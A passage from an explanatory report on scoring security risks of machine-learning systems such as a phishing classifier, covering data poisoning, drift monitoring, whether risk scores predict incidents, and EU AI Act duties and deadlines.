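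These connections suggest that a team that can fix only one weakness this month should start with the flaw in the library if outsiders can reach it, because an attacker who exploits it may be able to falsify the records and the alerts as well. If outsiders can't reach it, the monitor is probably the better choice. A fixed reference window takes little work to add and could expose a slow attack already under way, while tracing an old public corpus to its original mailboxes may be impossible.

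### Do the scores predict incidents?

None of the four methods comes with evidence that its ratings predict incidents. Huang and colleagues state that their method does not estimate how often attacks happen. Microsoft offers its ratings as a guide to decisions, and *SecMLOps* takes its likelihoods from the team's judgement.

Shapira and colleagues come closest to an outside check. Developers and researchers who worked with the six systems said whether they agreed with the top five attacks, and three specialists rated the results. The specialists gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy, which is decent evidence that the rankings seem sensible to people who know the subject. But the specialists saw the rankings before giving their opinions, and they worked as a group, so they may have influenced each other. Having each specialist rank the attacks alone first would have been a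 harder test.

The success rates behind the scores have limits too. They come from published experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. A language model extracted the figures from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

Testing the scores against real incidents would require many systems. Suppose researchers score 400 systems and follow them for a year, and eight of the 200 worst-rated (4%) have a security incident, compared with four of the 200 best-rated (2%). Even if the ratings were worthless, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 2,300 systems.

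Researchers would also have to find the incidents. A company with good lineage records and a good monitor will notice poisoning that another company misses, so the better-rated company could report more incidents. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by staging attacks on willing organisations and measuring how many succeed and how long recovery takes. EPSS is easier to check because it gives a separate forecast for each of many thousands of CVEs, and security companies can watch for attempts to exploit them.

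Until someone runs such a test, the provider can use these scores as a checklist and as a way to track its own progress under one fixed policy. A fall from 198 to 184 means that the provider has improved some controls on the list, not that a break-in has become 7% less likely.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act does not ask for a combined score, but it sets duties that touch all three risk factors. They fall on those who develop "high-risk" systems or put them on the market under their own name. Three articles matter most here:

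| Article | What it requires | Related risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Practices for managing training, validation and test data, covering how the data was collected, where it came from, and how people labelled, cleaned and combined it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Data lineage |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components | Data lineage and third-party components |
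| 72 | A documented plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after it goes on sale, for as long as it is in use | Drift monitoring |

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. None of the three articles prescribes row-level lineage records, a particular drift test or an SBOM, so developers still have to decide how much record-keeping and testing is enough. One of the scoring methods could help to document that decision, but a good score would not prove compliance. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method certifies a system under any outside scheme.

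The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit scoring, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice its duties should begin on the same dates.

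The phishing classifier would probably not count as high-risk. The Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. These three articles might therefore not apply to the mail provider's model, even if it protects millions of people from fraud.
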